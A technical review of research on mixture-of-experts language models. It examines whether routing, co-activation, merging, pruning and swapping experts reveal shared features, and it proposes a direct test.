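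Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that a small "standing committee" of experts receives most of the routing weight in every subject. They divided MMLU's multiple-choice questions into nine subject areas and listed the experts with the highest average routing weight in each. They compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They also measured how unequally the weight was distributed using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts have equal weight and approaches 1 when a few have nearly all of it.

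| Model | Experts chosen | Jaccard similarity between subjects | Gini coefficient | Gini if the same experts always shared all the weight equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.874 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.867 | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.867 | 0.947 | 0.938 |

A Jaccard similarity of 0.87 means two subjects share about seven of their top eight experts. In the layers that Wang, Xu and colleagues describe in detail, committees of two to five experts received 30% to 70.5% of the routing weight.

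But these results may come largely from where they measured the routing. By default, they recorded it only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice prompts often end in the same way. The last column of the table gives the values that would result if every question used the same experts with equal weights. The measured values are all slightly higher, so the measurement found almost no variety in routing. Routing must vary more across text in general, at least for OLMoE, because Muennighoff and colleagues found that web text uses its experts fairly evenly.

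Their other evidence avoids part of this problem. Common words such as "the" and "in", and question words such as "Which", reliably reached committee members in several subjects, while technical terms were spread over many experts. They also suppressed the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time, and the share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12% for layer 2 and to 3% for layer 26. As they acknowledge, they didn't compare this with suppressing other experts, so the committee may matter no more than any other group with as much routing weight.

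An expert that processes common words in every subject will share many tokens with almost any other expert, so that overlap is weak evidence that the two capture related features. Even a few such experts would complicate comparisons based on routing.

Broad categories cause a similar problem. *Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?* (2026) gives each of the 256 experts per layer in a Qwen model a profile of 14 numbers, which record how often the expert was active during four kinds of step in a mathematics solution and in each tenth of the solution. The average cosine similarity between profiles was above 0.886 in every layer, which the paper interprets as redundancy. But an expert that closes brackets and one that supplies variable names would both be active throughout most solutions, so they would have similar profiles. The result shows that experts don't divide the work by these categories, but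 they could divide it in other ways.

### How closely the router reflects the expert

Routing would be better evidence about experts if the router's weights depended on what the experts compute. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, show why training should create such a link. As noted earlier, training changes an expert's input weights along the vector x of each token that it processes. The router's row for that expert changes along the same vector. If r is this row and w is a row of W_gate or W_up, the gradients of the loss L, which determine these changes, are

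∂L/∂r = γx and ∂L/∂w = δx

where γ and δ are single numbers that can differ in size and sign. An expert that the router didn't choose gets no such update from that token. Over many tokens, both r and w become weighted sums of the vectors that the expert has processed.

This gives them a common history but doesn't make them equal. Each neuron has its own values of δ, so neurons can come to respond to different tokens within that history. The optimiser developers typically use also rescales the updates, so Ahrac and colleagues don't claim that the weights must end up aligned.

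Muennighoff and colleagues found that, after the first 1% of OLMoE's training, up to about 60% of the router's choices already matched those of the finished model. Most experts therefore process a fairly stable selection of tokens for most of their training, which gives the link between routing and features plenty of time to develop.

Ahrac and colleagues measured the link in trained models by running 1,000 Wikipedia titles through three of them and calculating the sizes of W_gate x and W_up x for every expert, including those the router didn't choose. The table shows how much larger these sizes were for the chosen experts, in standard deviations.

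| Model | Size of W_gate x | Size of W_up x |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.47 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.01 | +0.28 |

Chosen experts tend to respond more strongly than unchosen ones, but the difference is modest. If the response sizes follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means that a random chosen expert responds more strongly than a random unchosen one about 63% of the time. For Qwen's W_gate, the figure is about 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The total size of a response also doesn't show which neurons responded, so an expert could respond equally strongly to two tokens because of different features.

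Ahrac and colleagues also tested whether experts use the information that the router responds to. They kept OLMoE's routing fixed and removed the part of each chosen expert's input that lay along its router row. For comparison, they removed 32 other directions taken from the same expert's weights. The router's direction was among the five most damaging of the 33 to remove in 14 of the 16 layers. In the twelfth layer, removing it raised the loss 54 times as much as removing a typical comparison direction, but in the thirteenth, removing it slightly improved the model's predictions.

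This is good evidence that experts use the same information the router uses, but that information may not be specific to each expert. Load-balancing penalties change every router row on every token, even the rows of experts the router didn't choose. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models that differed only in how they balanced the load. In three layers, the average cosine between router rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the usual penalty, but 0.13 to 0.32 with a method that sends no balancing gradients to the router. Since OLMoE's developers used the penalty, its router rows probably share a large part, and removing that part could deprive every expert of the same general information.

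The router's rows share a common part that has no effect on which experts it picks. As with outputs, this common part raises the cosine similarity between every pair of rows unless researchers subtract the average row first.

The remaining information is mostly about which tokens an expert receives. Ahrac and colleagues replaced the learned router in a small model with running averages of the vectors sent to each expert, and perplexity rose by only 2.6%, from 15.01 to 15.40. A router row therefore works much like a summary of the expert's typical input. M-SMoE's grouping by router scores and RouterInterp's descriptions of experts both rely on such summaries, which contain little information about an expert's output. This fits Lo and colleagues' finding that experts with similar router rows had somewhat similar W_gate weights but not similar W_down weights.

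### What it means when the router picks two experts together

Researchers often look at co-activation, which is the share of expert A's tokens that also go to expert B:

co-activation(A, B) = (tokens sent to both) / (tokens sent to A)

Researchers disagree about what high co-activation between experts means. *BuddyMoE* (2025) treats it as a sign that two experts are redundant. Muennighoff and colleagues likewise suggest that such experts might be suitable for merging, and interpret OLMoE's generally low co-activation as a sign of little redundancy. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) makes the same inference from low co-activation in its own models. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Specialization through Collaboration*, instead take frequent co-activation as evidence that experts work together, each contributing something different.

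Tang and colleagues added up the routing weights for each of 2,812 exam questions in five subjects and looked for groups of experts that tended to be active on the same questions. Removing the groups most associated with mathematics lowered mathematics accuracy by 21.7% relative to the full model, while removing other groups and keeping those lowered it by only 5.7%.

They also used the groups to decide which experts to prune. With a quarter of DeepSeek-MoE's experts removed, their method averaged 65.0% on five tests, compared with 62.8% for a method they attribute to Zhang and colleagues and 52.4% for random removal. The full model scored 69.2%.

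These results show that the groups matter for particular subjects, but they don't show that a group's members do different things, because removing a whole group would do the same damage whether its members duplicated or complemented each other. Many of the groups also span several layers, and an expert in layer 5 can't simply replace one in layer 6, because each layer works on the previous layer's output. Even two experts in the same layer might never process the same token, since one could handle the numbers in a question and the other the words.

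Similar experts may well appear together. If their router rows are nearly equal, their scores will be too, so the router will usually pick both or neither. But it can't pick both in a model that uses only one routed expert per token, such as Llama 4. They may also be kept apart by a property that has nothing to do with their function. Suppose the router's rows for two experts are

r_A = m + u and r_B = m − u

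where m responds to mathematical formulas and u is positive for English text and negative for Chinese. The difference between their scores is 2u · x, so expert A tends to get the English formulas and expert B the Chinese ones. The experts could do exactly the same thing with formulas and still have a co-activation near zero. This could happen in the early and late layers, where Bandarkar and colleagues found that routing depends strongly on language.

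Experts with different functions, such as those for closing brackets and variable names, can appear together just as easily as experts with similar functions. Two experts can therefore have similar or different functions whether or not they appear together.

| | Router often picks both | Router rarely picks both |
|---|---|---|
| Same features | Nearly equal router rows | Same work in two languages |
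| Different features | Different tasks within a formula | Place names and family members |

Training could make experts chosen for the same token more alike, because they all receive the same error signal from the layer's output, which pushes their outputs in similar directions. But training also puts little pressure on one expert to learn what another already supplies. Tian and colleagues found that adding lower-ranked experts often improved predictions, which suggests that experts chosen together are not always redundant.

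Co-activation also depends on how often each expert is used. If expert B processes half of all tokens, it will also process about half of expert A's tokens, even if the two are unrelated. In *FLAME-MoE*, the highest co-activation in a layer rose from 0.38 near the start of the model to 0.70 in layer 18, but without knowing how often each expert was active, we can't tell how much of this reflects a real link between experts. Dividing co-activation by B's overall share of tokens would correct for how often B is used.

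Experts 23 and 48 in OLMoE's layer 7 have a co-activation of 60%. If tokens were spread evenly and at random, it would be 11%, so the two are clearly linked. Both specialise in connecting words. Expert 23 ranks first for many uses of "Therefore", "So" and "But", and expert 48 for many uses of "Then", "instead" and "compared". They could be near-copies, or one could track how two sentences relate while the other predicts the grammar of what follows. The word lists would differ in either case, because only one expert can rank first for each token. To find out, researchers would need to compare the two experts' outputs for the same words, including words that the router sends to only one of them.

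## What merging, removing and replacing experts can show

Changing the experts might show whether two of them do the same thing, which routing records can't establish. If engineers merge a group of experts and the model still works, those experts may have relied on the same features. But the model may have had more experts than it needed, so that merging almost any of them would have done little harm, or the tests may have missed the damage. To tell these explanations apart, researchers also need to merge random or deliberately dissimilar groups of the same sizes. If those merges work equally well, the original result is weak evidence that the experts in its groups shared more features than those in other groups.

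### Similar groups against random ones

Few researchers have compared merging experts with similar outputs to merging random groups of experts in mixture-of-experts language models. Li, Zhu and colleagues did this with Sub-MoE on Mixtral, and the output-based groups scored only three points higher than the random ones. After subtracting the score expected from guessing, the random groups kept about 82% of the full model's performance and the output-based groups about 91%, so most of the retained performance didn't depend on output similarity.

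*PuzzleMoE* (2025) merges experts in pairs, chosen at random by default because random pairs did about as well as pairs chosen by a search. This is evidence for general redundancy, but random pairing should do less harm here than it would with ordinary averaging, because the method uses masks to select which individual weights the two experts share and lets each expert keep some of its own.

Retraining makes other comparisons harder to interpret. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested seven alternatives, including random grouping, to the router scores that M-SMoE uses to group experts. But they normally train the merged model to imitate the original, which may let it recover from a bad grouping. *Pruning and Distilling* also retrained its models, and it compared output clustering with a non-random grouping. That grouping ranked the experts by importance and assigned them to groups in turn, which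 spread the important ones evenly.

Chen and colleagues found that K-means clustering by weights lost 12.96 points on a Qwen model when it started from random centres instead of fixed ones. This isn't a comparison with random groups, because K-means still sorts the experts by similarity after a random start. The drop shows only that the procedure is unstable.

*Dropping Experts, Recombining Neurons* (2025) comes closer to testing merges of dissimilar experts. Its method removes some experts and reuses segments of them in the remaining experts if the segments are similar enough. With four experts left in the instruction-tuned Mixtral, the average score was 64.1 with no similarity requirement and 70.9 with a threshold of 0.4, which kept about 30% of the segments in use. Stricter thresholds lowered the score again. With six experts left, the 0.4 threshold raised the score only from 78.5 to 79.3.

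Reusing a few similar segments therefore worked better than reusing all segments or almost none. This suggests that parts of the removed experts had useful counterparts in the remaining experts, which fits Zhuo and colleagues' finding that even the closest experts match only partially. Some of the gain may come from changing the remaining experts less, so reusing a random 30% of segments would have been a better comparison.

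The most thorough comparison comes from a different kind of merging. Li, Han and Ji (2026), in *Change Partners at Every Layer*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the image model CLIP, each for its own classification task, and merged the copies in groups. They call each copy an expert, but there is no router, because the user tells the system which task an image belongs to. When they kept all groups the same size, groups of similar experts were less accurate than random groups in 17 of 20 comparisons. The table shows four of these comparisons, all with ten groups.

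| Merging method and grouping | Random groups | Similar groups |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition of weight changes, same groups throughout | 57.4% | 57.7% |
| Simple addition, new groups for each weight matrix | 61.9% | 60.4% |
| TSV-M, same groups throughout | 73.8% | 71.2% |
| TSV-M, new groups for each weight matrix | 78.4% | 75.3% |

The TSV-M method reduces interference between the merged weights. Li, Han and Ji suggest that grouping similar experts works badly when the groups can change between weight matrices because the same experts keep ending up together. About 30% of pairs recurred from one weight matrix to another, compared with 9% under random grouping. The errors from repeated pairs tend to point in the same direction, so they add up.

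This explanation doesn't apply directly to routed experts, because an expert in one layer of a language model has no particular counterpart in the next. The experiment also compared weights rather than outputs. Still, similarity was clearly a poor guide to merging in this experiment once the groups were the same size, so merging similar experts may not work well. None of these studies deliberately grouped the least similar experts, which would have been the strongest test of whether similarity matters.

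### The cost of giving two experts one output

A failed merge is also hard to interpret. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, argue that merging causes an error even if the merged expert is the best possible average of the originals. Consider two experts, i and j, and let r be expert i's share of their combined gate value:

r = gᵢ / (gᵢ + gⱼ)

Their original contribution to the layer's output is then

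gᵢfᵢ + gⱼfⱼ = (gᵢ + gⱼ) × [r fᵢ + (1 − r) fⱼ]

The router can change r from token to token. A merged expert has to use a fixed mixture, α fᵢ + (1 − α) fⱼ, which HC-SMoE and M-SMoE multiply by the summed gate value. Subtracting the merged contribution from the original leaves

(gᵢ + gⱼ) × (r − α) × (fᵢ − fⱼ)

The error is the average squared length of this difference. If its three factors are roughly unrelated across tokens, the best α is the average of r, and

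error ≈ E[(gᵢ + gⱼ)²] × Var(r) × E‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖²

The error is zero if the router always mixes the experts in the same proportion or if their outputs are identical. Otherwise, no choice of α makes it zero.

For example, suppose the two gate values always add up to 0.5, and r is 0.9 on half of the tokens and 0.1 on the other half. The average of r is 0.5, and both values are 0.4 away from it, so the variance is 0.16. With a squared gap of 4 between the outputs, the error is 0.5² × 0.16 × 4 = 0.16.

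The earlier pair of experts that output (1, x) and (1, −x) has this squared gap. Before the merge, the pair contributes (0.5, 0.4x) when r is 0.9 and (0.5, −0.4x) when r is 0.1. After the merge, it always contributes (0.5, 0), which loses the feature that both experts detect. A failed merge therefore doesn't rule out shared features.

Merging introduces some error even when the experts' outputs are fairly similar. If two experts' outputs have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.9, and the gate values and ratios are the same as before, the error vector is about 18% as long as the pair's original contribution. One such error might be harmless, but HC-SMoE merges experts in every layer, so the errors can build up.

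The derivation makes several simplifications. It averages the experts' outputs, whereas real methods average their weights. It also treats the three factors as independent, which they may not be. If the router shifts most strongly between two experts on the tokens where their outputs differ most, as a useful router would, the true error is larger than the formula predicts.

Lasby and colleagues describe the harm from merging as a loss of the router's control over each expert. In models with many experts, the lost control probably has more to do with choosing between two experts than with mixing them. If Qwen3-30B-A3B's router chose at random, about 97% of the tokens that used either expert in a given pair would use only one. On those tokens r is 0 or 1, and the merge replaces the chosen expert with an average that includes the other. The error then depends mainly on how much the two experts'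 outputs differ.

Removing an expert has a different cost. The router still controls every remaining expert separately, and an error occurs only on tokens that would have used the removed expert. The next expert in line takes its place, and the other gate values adjust. REAP, the method that Lasby and colleagues propose, removes the experts with the lowest score

Sⱼ = average of gⱼ(x) ‖fⱼ(x)‖ over the tokens sent to expert j

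REAP scores each expert by how much it typically contributes when the router chooses it. The score ignores similarity, so REAP can remove an expert that resembles no other, or keep two that are nearly identical. If REAP works as well as merging, engineers don't need to find experts with shared features to shrink a model.

### Multiple-choice and generative tests

Lasby and colleagues compared the methods on the eight multiple-choice tests that Chen and colleagues used, and on tasks that require a written answer. The table gives some of their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A language model graded the creative writing.

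| Method | Experts removed | Multiple choice | Code | Mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | None | 72.1% | 55.8% | 88.7% | 81.1% |
| M-SMoE | A quarter | 55.8% | 53.7% | 88.6% | 80.5% |
| HC-SMoE | A quarter | 67.4% | 50.5% | 84.9% | 49.7% |
| REAP | A quarter | 66.5% | 55.1% | 88.8% | 80.4% |
| M-SMoE | Half | 45.1% | 39.7% | 83.1% | 72.5% |
| HC-SMoE | Half | 54.2% | 36.4% | 72.8% | 0.8% |
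| REAP | Half | 50.3% | 54.1% | 85.7% | 71.8% |

When the number of experts was halved, HC-SMoE had the best multiple-choice score of the three methods, but the resulting model lost about a third of the full model's code score and nearly all of its ability to write a story. Judging by the multiple-choice tests alone, merging would have seemed to preserve more than removal did. Results were similar on the 107-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air. With half as many experts, HC-SMoE scored 56.4% on multiple choice and 70.0% on mathematics, while REAP scored 55.4% and 85.7%.

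Part of the explanation is that multiple-choice tests don't require the model to write anything. The researcher gives the model each possible answer and checks which one it assigns the highest probability. When the models did write, Lasby and colleagues found that the merged models produced more repetitive text, and that their predictions moved away from the original model's faster than REAP's did as an answer got longer.

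Multiple-choice scores can also fall more than mathematics or code scores when experts are merged or removed. With a quarter of the experts gone, M-SMoE lost 16 points on multiple-choice tests, while its mathematics score barely changed. With half of the experts left, REAP kept 97% of the full model's code score but only about 42% of the full model's margin over guessing on multiple choice.

The calibration text probably explains much of this. Lasby and colleagues calibrated on programming examples for both the code and the multiple-choice results in the table, and on mathematics problems for the mathematics results. When they used general web text instead, multiple-choice scores rose slightly but code scores collapsed, in some cases to zero. A compressed model may keep the abilities its calibration text covers and lose others, so a good score on one kind of task is weak evidence that it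 has preserved the experts' knowledge as a whole.

The same problem may affect newer tests by Kim and colleagues, who calibrated on general web text and found large losses in mathematics and coding. After HC-SMoE removed an eighth of OLMoE's experts, the model's knowledge score fell from 59.0% to 58.0%, while its average on mathematics and coding fell from 39.2% to 22.3%. After M-SMoE removed a quarter of LFM2's experts, its knowledge score fell from 62.1% to 51.1%, and its mathematics and coding score fell from 67.6% to 1.1%. Merging clearly did serious damage, most of which did not show up in the knowledge scores, but calibrating on different text might have reduced it.

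Removal works surprisingly well in very large models. When REAP removed half of the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B, the code score fell only from 63.6% to 61.9%. In Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters, it fell from 63.1% to 62.4%. Multiple-choice scores fell further, by 5.8 and 13.7 points respectively. REAP doesn't try to transfer the removed experts' knowledge to the others, so half of the experts were evidently unnecessary for most of the coding tests. If merging the experts had given the same code scores, shared features wouldn't have been needed to explain them.

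HC-SMoE may succeed for a similar reason, since it leaves many experts unmerged. Lasby and colleagues likened these unmerged experts to the ones that survive pruning, and found that most of the others end up in a few very large groups with tens of members each. Limiting groups to 32 experts sharply lowered the coding scores, much as Kim and colleagues' limit of two did. A good benchmark score may therefore be weak evidence that the experts in a large group were alike.

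### Better ways to merge

Merging experts with related features might also fail because of how engineers combine the weights. Lasby and colleagues found that the weights of experts in the same group were much further apart than the weights of a model before and after fine-tuning. Reordering the neurons to match didn't bring the weights close. This is moderate evidence that grouped experts don't have matching neurons, but they could still express the same features through different combinations of neurons.

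An experiment by Kim and colleagues confirms that the merging method affects performance even when the experts are the same. They chose pairs of experts at random and merged each pair in two ways, by averaging the weights directly and by averaging compressed versions of the weights that a separate network had learned. The second method did better for all five pairs on knowledge, mathematics and coding.

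They also found that merging worked better when pairs could come from different layers. With a quarter of LFM2's experts removed, this raised the mathematics and coding average from 54.6% to 56.7% and the knowledge average from 53.6% to 54.8%. Two experts in different layers normally process different vectors, so merging them successfully doesn't show that they do the same thing to the same input. The improvement may come from the wider choice of pairs, which makes it easier to find experts with closely matching weights.

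*MergeMoE* tries to fix the merging step by fitting the merged expert to the outputs of the original ones. One large expert can reproduce the average of several experts' outputs exactly if it contains all their neurons side by side, with each expert's output weights scaled by that expert's share of the average. But the large expert takes up as much memory as the originals, so the method has to reduce the number of neurons.

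To do this, it averages the experts' W_gate and W_up matrices, weighted by how often the router uses each expert. It runs sample text through the averaged neurons and records their activations in a matrix P. A second matrix, Q, records the activations of all the original neurons on the same text. The method then finds the matrix T that best satisfies

T P ≈ Q

by least squares, which minimises the total squared error. It multiplies the original output weights by T, so that the merged expert's few neurons imitate the many original ones as closely as possible.

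The table compares averages over seven tests. The tests include multiple-choice questions and finding the answer to a question in a passage.

| Model | Experts merged | Full model | M-SMoE | MergeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 to 64, in 20 of 48 layers | 74.8% | 72.9% | 73.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 60 to 30, in 14 of 24 layers | 70.0% | 65.3% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 64 to 28, in 12 of 28 layers | 67.8% | 66.3% | 66.7% |

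MergeMoE improves on M-SMoE by a modest 0.4 to 1.3 points on average. The largest gain on a single test was 2.7 points, for Qwen1.5 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. MergeMoE's samples came from the same datasets as the tests, which probably helped. When the samples came from a set of science questions instead, the HellaSwag score fell from 71.6% to 67.9%, slightly below M-SMoE's 68.9%.

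A further experiment on the Qwen1.5 model separates the loss caused by grouping experts from the loss caused by merging their weights. The researchers kept the same groups but replaced each merged expert with the exact average of its members' outputs, which removes any error from combining the weights. Over five tests, this version averaged 68.1%, compared with 66.9% for MergeMoE and 71.6% for the full model. About three quarters of the loss therefore came from giving each group a single output. A better way of combining the weights could not recover that part without changing the groups or restoring separate control over their members.

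This supports Lasby and colleagues' argument that grouping itself does some harm. It is weaker evidence about output similarity, because MergeMoE groups experts by their W_gate and W_up weights, which determine when neurons fire but not what they add to the output. Experts in the same group could therefore have quite different outputs.

The least-squares step could be useful for studying features as well as for compression. If the averaged neurons could reproduce nearly all the original activations, the experts would have much in common internally, at least on the sample text. The error in the fit measures this much more directly than a benchmark score does.

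### Removing experts one token at a time

Merging changes many experts at once, so a smaller intervention may be easier to interpret. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed single experts for single tokens and measured the change in next-token loss. They tested whether the statistics engineers use for pruning predict which removals matter.

The researchers tested five layers in each of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The statistics were how often the router uses an expert, the typical size of its output, how much that size varies, and its average gate value when active. At each of 200 token positions per test, the researchers ranked the active experts by one statistic, then removed only the highest-ranked expert and, in a separate run, only the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic predicted how much an expert mattered, removing the highest-ranked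 one should have done more damage.

None of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model gave a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests, and all the effects were below 0.23 standard deviations. The researchers then ranked experts by their router weight on the particular token. This predicted the damage in OLMoE's last layer, with an effect of 0.231, but made no reliable difference anywhere else. The audit doesn't directly contradict REAP, because its samples were too small to rule out weak effects and it tested output size and gate value separately, whereas REAP multiplies them.

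A second experiment may explain the result. The researchers removed up to seven of the eight experts that OLMoE had chosen for a token, starting with those with the highest router weights. In the five layers they tested among the first ten, removing seven raised the average loss by less than 0.083, equivalent to making the correct token at most about 8% less probable. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, equivalent to a drop in probability of about 35%.

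Engmann and colleagues conclude that most ways of choosing experts to prune look harmless in the earlier layers because most removals there are harmless. The same reasoning applies to merging. If a model can do without seven of a token's eight experts in one layer, a merge in that layer can succeed even if the merged experts aren't similar. The last layer is a better place to look for evidence of similarity. This agrees with Tian and colleagues, who added experts one at a time and found that later-ranked experts helped most in OLMoE's last layer, the sixteenth.

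The experiment changed one layer at a time, so it doesn't show that a model could lose seven experts in every early layer at once. Small errors from each layer can add up. An average over tokens can also hide a few tokens for which the removed experts mattered a lot.

### Replacing one expert with another

Replacing experts tests their similarity more directly than removing them because the number of active experts stays the same. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* tested replacement on correct solutions that four models had written to difficult mathematics problems. For each token, the researchers compared the router's choice of experts in one layer with 32 alternative sets of the same size, drawn from the 32 experts with the highest router scores. They left the rest of the model unchanged and recorded the probability of the next token in the correct solution.

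They then sorted the tokens by the average probability under the alternative sets. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B's last layer.

| Average probability under the alternatives | Share of tokens | Router's choice | Best set tested | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.2 points |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 11.0 points |
| 50% or below | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 20.4 points |

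On almost four fifths of tokens, the choice of experts hardly mattered. This is partly by construction, since a token enters the top row only if the alternatives also predict it well, but the size of the group is still informative. Many of these predictions may be so easy that the rest of the model has nearly determined them before the last layer. Experts can replace each other on such tokens without sharing any features.

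The choice mattered much more on the hardest tokens. The largest differences in the other three models' last layers were 11.8 points for gpt-oss-20b, 20.8 for OLMoE and 24.9 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Some of the gap comes from picking the best of 33 results, since one set would come out ahead even by chance. But when the researchers retrained only the last router to prefer the better sets, Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b solved slightly more competition problems, so at least some of those sets must have been useful beyond the tokens on which the researchers found them.

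These results help explain how a compressed model can do well on average and still fail at long answers. If 7% of tokens are this sensitive, a 200-token solution contains about 14 of them, and an error on any one could make the rest of the solution wrong. Someone testing whether two experts are interchangeable should therefore focus on the tokens that depend on which expert is used, rather than averaging over all tokens.

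Some systems already replace experts in normal use, to avoid waiting for an expert that isn't in memory. *OrderMoE* (2026), designed for running a model across several small devices, groups experts with similar routing behaviour and treats the members of each group as possible substitutes. It goes through the experts in a layer from the most to the least used. Each expert joins the group whose leading expert is most similar to it, or starts a new group if no leader is similar enough. The similarity threshold determines the number of groups.

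If expert B replaces expert A without a change in gate value, the layer's output changes by

gₐ × (f_B − fₐ)

where gₐ and fₐ are A's gate value and output. The experiment leaves both experts' weights intact, so it avoids the problems of averaging neurons and of giving two experts one output. With a gate value of 0.1 and a squared gap of 4, the squared error is only 0.04. Later layers might ignore a change that small, so even a successful replacement needs a comparison with random substitutes.

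If B does clearly better than a random substitute, it can to some degree replace A on the tokens tested. The reverse may not be true. An expert that closes brackets in both LaTeX and computer code could replace one that handles only LaTeX, but the narrower expert would fail on code. To show that the two are interchangeable, researchers would have to test B on A's tokens and A on B's.

Interchangeable experts can still detect different features. Replacing the formula detector from the earlier example with the backslash detector would not change the model's output on mathematics papers, where formulas and backslashes occur together. The difference would appear only on text where one occurs without the other.

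## How to test the assumption directly

Experts that detect different features can still pass a swap test, so a direct test has to examine features as well as outputs. Researchers could measure how similar every pair of experts in a layer is in both outputs and features, check whether the pairs with the most similar outputs also share the most features, and then swap experts to see which ones can replace each other. Published studies provide methods for most of these steps, but none of those described here combines them.

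### Studies that already compare experts' features

In the closest precedent, Zhuo and colleagues compared all 8,128 pairs of experts in each of three Qwen3-30B-A3B layers by the features each expert dominates. For layer 30, they also had a language model name each expert from descriptions of its features and sort the experts into 11 groups, such as computing, mathematics and text formatting.

Both experts belonged to the same group in 12.8% of all pairs. The share was 5.5% among pairs with no features in common, and 95% among the 20 pairs with an overlap above 0.05. The largest overlap, 0.098, was between two experts that handle punctuation. Experts with a higher overlap therefore seem to do related work. Some of this agreement was inevitable, because the language model named the experts from the same features that determine the overlap. But shared features typically made up only about 12%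 of either expert's set in those 20 pairs, so they probably don't explain all of the agreement.

Zhuo and colleagues didn't report how similar the same experts' outputs were. In *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, Lo and colleagues gave every expert in a layer that layer's normal input vectors, then compared the similarity of the experts' outputs with the similarity of their weights. The two similarities matched in Mixtral but not in DeepSeek-MoE or Grok-1, so a positive result might hold only for upcycled models.

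Probes are another way to compare experts. In *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe on each of OLMoE's 1,024 experts to tell morally charged sentences from neutral ones. Of these probes, 1,020 were more than 75% accurate, and in the best layer all 64 were above 84%. An accurate probe is therefore weak evidence of what distinguishes one expert from another. Each expert's input was also the average vector of a whole text, which it would never receive in normal use.

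A stricter test is to train a probe on one expert and apply it to another. Reblitz-Richardson didn't try this, but Alpman (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, transferred probes between whole language models, using unlabelled text to align them. Better alignment didn't mean better transfer, so similarity scores can't replace the transfer test. Simple "mean-shift" probes, which need no tuning, transferred best.

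Jiao, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested swaps in *Improving Parameter Utilization by Sharing Neural Experts Across Layers in Transformers*. They used CKA to find experts in shallow layers that could replace experts in deep ones. These replacements raised perplexity moderately, and much less than random ones did. They took this to mean that experts are largely interchangeable across layers, but they didn't check whether the experts shared features.

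| Part of the test | Closest precedent | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Output similarity for every pair | Zhang and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | Giving more weight to tokens that the pair actually processes |
| Overlap in triggers | Lasy and colleagues | Measuring what the expert uses, not what the router uses |
| Overlap in written features | Zhuo and colleagues | Scoring the same pairs for output similarity |
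| Matched neurons | Lo and colleagues | Scoring what each neuron reads and writes together, for every pair |
| Probe transfer | Alpman, between whole models | Transfer between experts |
| Swaps against random swaps | Jiao and colleagues, between layers | Swaps within a layer, for pairs with known feature overlap |

### Scoring the pairs

OLMoE is a good place to start because its experts began from random weights and it has no shared experts. Shared experts could make the test less sensitive. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) traced which parts of Gemma 4 26B-A4B influenced its predictions on 23 prompts. In most layers, the routed experts together accounted for about half of the influence at most.

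Each OLMoE layer has 64 experts, or 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs. The researchers would score the similarity of each pair's outputs twice, once on a common sample that every expert processes and once on the tokens that the router sends to at least one of the two experts. If routing were random, a million-token sample would give about 236,000 tokens per pair for the second score.

Feature overlap needs several scores, because two experts can read the same things and write different ones. To compare triggers, researchers could train a sparse autoencoder on the vectors entering the experts, then remove one feature at a time from an expert's input while keeping the routing fixed. The expert's sensitivity to feature k is

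tᵢ(k) = E‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x − zₖdₖ)‖

where zₖ is how active the feature is, dₖ is its direction, and the average covers tokens on which the feature is active. Two experts with similar lists of sensitivities respond to similar features. Unlike RouterInterp, this method would let any number of experts have the same feature.

The researchers could compare what experts write by projecting each expert's outputs onto the model's vocabulary to see which words they promote. Herbst and colleagues used this technique mainly in middle and late layers because it is unreliable in early ones. But experts with similar outputs will promote similar words almost by definition, so a correlation between output similarity and similarity in promoted words would be weak evidence for the assumption, much weaker than agreement on triggers or neurons.

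For neurons, *Shape Mutating Expert Compression* joins each neuron's weights from W_gate, W_up and W_down into one vector and finds the one-to-one matching between two experts with the smallest total squared distance. This can miss real matches. Doubling a neuron's W_up weights and halving its W_down weights changes nothing about what it does, but it does change the distance. A better score for a pair of neurons would be

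cos(gate₁, gate₂) × cos(up₁, up₂) × cos(down₁, down₂)

with a score of zero if the gate cosine is negative. Rescaling then has no effect, and neither does reversing the signs of both the W_up and W_down weights.

Probe transfer works best on expert outputs, because all experts write to the same running state. A probe trained on one expert's neurons would be meaningless on another's, because matching neurons can be in different positions. A simple probe for a concept is the difference between an expert's average output on tokens with the concept and its average output on tokens without it. Researchers would train this probe on expert A, subtract each expert's average output from its individual outputs, and measure how well the probe ranks expert B's tokens with the concept above those without it.

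Even a random network can preserve a lot of information. In *SAEBench* (2025), probes on a trained model's running state were 94% accurate, but those on a randomly initialised model still reached 84%. Transfer is less vulnerable to this problem because two random experts would be unlikely to write a concept in the same direction. However, it can miss shared features if two trained experts detect the same concept but write it in different directions.

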